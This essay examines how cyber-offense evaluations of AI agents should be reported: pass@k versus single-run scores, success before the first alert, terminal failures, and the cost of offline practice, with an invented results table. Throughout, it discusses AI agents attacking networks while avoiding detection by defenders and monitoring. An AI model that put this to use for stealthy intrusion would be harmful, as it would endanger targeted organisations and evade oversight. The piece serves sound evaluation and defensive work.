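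Repeated submissions improved results on all five main benchmarks. Feedback helped most on two, a set of expert questions and a set of software repairs, where a wrong answer could guide the next attempt. Spreading the budget across separate runs helped most on question-and-answer tasks and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its state.

Hacking tasks also keep their state, which suggests that much of the useful retrying in a hacking test may happen within runs rather than between them. A reader who checks only the k in pass@k could miss most of it. But this is an inference from other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues included older results from The Last Ones and from 71 smaller hacking tasks, but left them out of their analysis of submissions and feedback because AISI had collected them separately.

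In those hacking tests, the model learned whether it had completed the task but got no signals of partial progress. The completion feedback probably helps little when the answer is a secret flag, since a model can hardly guess the flag without breaking in. Feedback on candidate exploits would help far more.

The researchers recommend that testers publish performance at a range of computing budgets, along with the rules on submissions and feedback. A single score at a small budget can understate a model's ability, and they found that this gap may grow as models improve. For The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens per run. A curve up to that limit shows what an attacker gains by using more tokens in a run, but it counts a token used for private analysis the same as one used for a failed login that defenders could see. A curve for a live attacker needs a second axis for failed attempts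 or alerts.

### Consistency is only partly a measure of stealth

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) connects reliability with avoiding detection. After analysing past incidents that caused severe harm, OpenAI concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and "consistency in operations", which lets an attacker do damage on a larger scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI assigned consistency a separate benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reliably find and exploit real flaws in open-source web applications.

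Pass@1 is the natural score for this skill. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs has a pass@12 of about 93% if its runs are independent, so pass@12 would make it look almost as consistent as a model that never fails. OpenAI used pass@12 for hacking tasks in its report on o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's two reasons for valuing consistency, attacking many targets and avoiding discovery, call for different evidence. An attacker who wants to hit a thousand companies needs a high success rate per run, which pass@1 measures directly. Avoiding discovery depends on what happens during the run. Two models might have the same pass@1 of 90%, but if one succeeds after a single careful request and the other sends 40 malformed requests first, the second is much easier to catch.

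OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks. The scenarios had no defences or monitoring that could detect and disrupt the model, and they contained fewer distractions than a network that has been in use for years. The company treated excellent results on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for its "High" rating, which was reasonable because the tests measure p and leave out q.

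Some evaluators have good reasons to want more than a single-run score. Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work at the penetration-testing company Ethiack, argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) that testers should also combine the findings of several runs. Different runs may explore different parts of a target, and a customer who pays for regular security tests benefits from the combined findings.

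Suppose a target has ten flaws and two agents each find five per run on average. The first agent always finds the same five, so three runs still find five. The second has an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw in each run, so three runs find almost nine on average. The second agent is better for the customer, and for an attacker with a copy of the software, but it has little advantage if there is only one run.

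Conde and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average and spread of single runs next to the combined results, along with the time and cost of each run. They also warn that when a test has only a few runs, finding no statistically significant difference between two agents doesn't mean they are equally good. Their protocol suits security tests that the owner has agreed to. To judge an attacker, a reader also needs to know what the owner would have noticed.

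### A procedure for reporting live and offline results

A tester can collect most of the missing information without hiring a security team to defend against the agent. The tester mainly needs to switch on the monitoring, keep good logs and settle the rules before the first run.

The report should first state what resets and when. Restoring the machines between runs is normal, but a reader also needs to know whether the agent keeps any memory of earlier runs. Resets within a run matter just as much, so the report should specify how soon a crashed service restarts or a locked account reopens.

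Next, the tester should log attempts as they arrive at the target rather than count the agent's commands, because one command can send thousands of password guesses. For each attempt, the log should include the time, the step of the attack, whether the attempt worked, and whether it caused an alert, a crash or a lockout. The tester should count answers submitted to the test's scoring program separately, because a real attacker has no such program.

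The tester also has to decide in advance which failures count as terminal, because choosing after seeing the results can make almost any model look harmless or dangerous. The rule should describe a particular kind of defender, such as a company whose staff isolate a machine within 30 minutes of a serious alert. A lockout that delays the agent shouldn't count as terminal unless the delay makes the attacker miss a deadline.

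Total success can then appear next to success before the first alert. The table below shows both for 20 invented runs, in 16 of which the agent eventually reached its goal.

| Time defenders need to remove the attacker after the first alert | Runs that reached the goal in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 20 | 3–38% |
| 30 minutes | 5 of 20 | 9–49% |
| 8 hours | 12 of 20 | 36–81% |
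| They never respond | 16 of 20 | 56–94% |

The bottom row is the usual score, and the top row is the share of runs that succeeded with no prior alert. A hospital with nobody on duty at night might use the third row, while a bank with a round-the-clock security team might use the second. Readers can choose a row without relying on the tester's guess about how quickly defenders respond.

This calculation works even if nobody responded during the test. Until a defender acts, defended and undefended runs are the same if the agent can't tell whether anyone is watching. The tester can therefore cut each run off when a response would have ended it. This doesn't work for milder responses, such as a password reset that leaves the attacker with other ways in. The agent would have behaved differently after such a response, and only a test with a real defender can show how.

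It would also help to run the whole set twice, once with no instructions about alerts and once with instructions to avoid them. Without the second run, the top row may apply only to a careless attacker.

Offline practice should be a separate stage with its own reported cost. The tester gives the agent a copy of the target containing only what an outsider could obtain, lets it practise up to a stated budget, and then starts the measured runs on a separate network. The agent keeps its tools and notes from practice. The report can then give the cost of practice alongside the live results, so readers can see whether more practice leads to fewer alerts.

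A summary of the invented example might read: "After $2,000 of practice on a copy, the agent reached its goal in 16 of 20 live runs, and in 3 of them before any alert." This is one sentence longer than a headline score and includes most of the information that the headline omits.

Twenty extra runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would come to roughly $3,400, probably less than the cost of building a realistic network and monitoring it properly.

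### How a better report can still mislead

Reporting successes and alerts separately is more useful than combining them into one score. Suppose each alert lowers the score by ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds but sets off four alerts gets 60%, and so does one that succeeds 60% of the time without setting off any. Yet the first is a serious threat to a company that ignores its alerts, while the second is a serious threat to almost anyone. Changing the penalty can't fix this, because the harm an alert does to the attacker depends on who receives it.

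Success before the first alert also depends on how sensitive the alarms are. A tester could push it to zero by flagging every login, but real security staff would soon ignore a system that their colleagues set off all day. The test network therefore needs simulated users doing ordinary work, and the report should give the number of false alarms as well as the number caused by the agent. A range without real users, like Zero Energy, has no ordinary activity for an attacker to blend into and no innocent alerts to distract defenders, so its scores could be too high or too low.

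A low figure can also be falsely reassuring. If all 12 runs on a range set off an alert before reaching the goal, the true rate of quiet success could still be as high as 22%, by the same calculation that gives a lower bound of 78% for 12 successes in 12 runs. For an attacker with many targets, 22% is a very good success rate. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 runs with no quiet successes, or about $10,000 at $168 a run.

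Even a precise figure applies only to the model, instructions and monitoring that the tester used. A basic alerting product flagged nothing on AISI's own systems, so a tester relying on it would have counted every success as quiet. A newer model might need a tenth as many attempts. The tester should name the monitoring products and say when the test will need repeating. A developer shouldn't relax its safeguards because an agent looked noisy in one set-up.

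Testers should limit how much of this they publish. A detailed log of which actions set off alerts and which didn't would help defenders, but attackers could also use it to learn what to avoid. Counts for each run and each broad step are enough to judge a score. Testers can give the full logs to the model's developer, the makers of the security products and government evaluators, who can check the counts without making the logs public.
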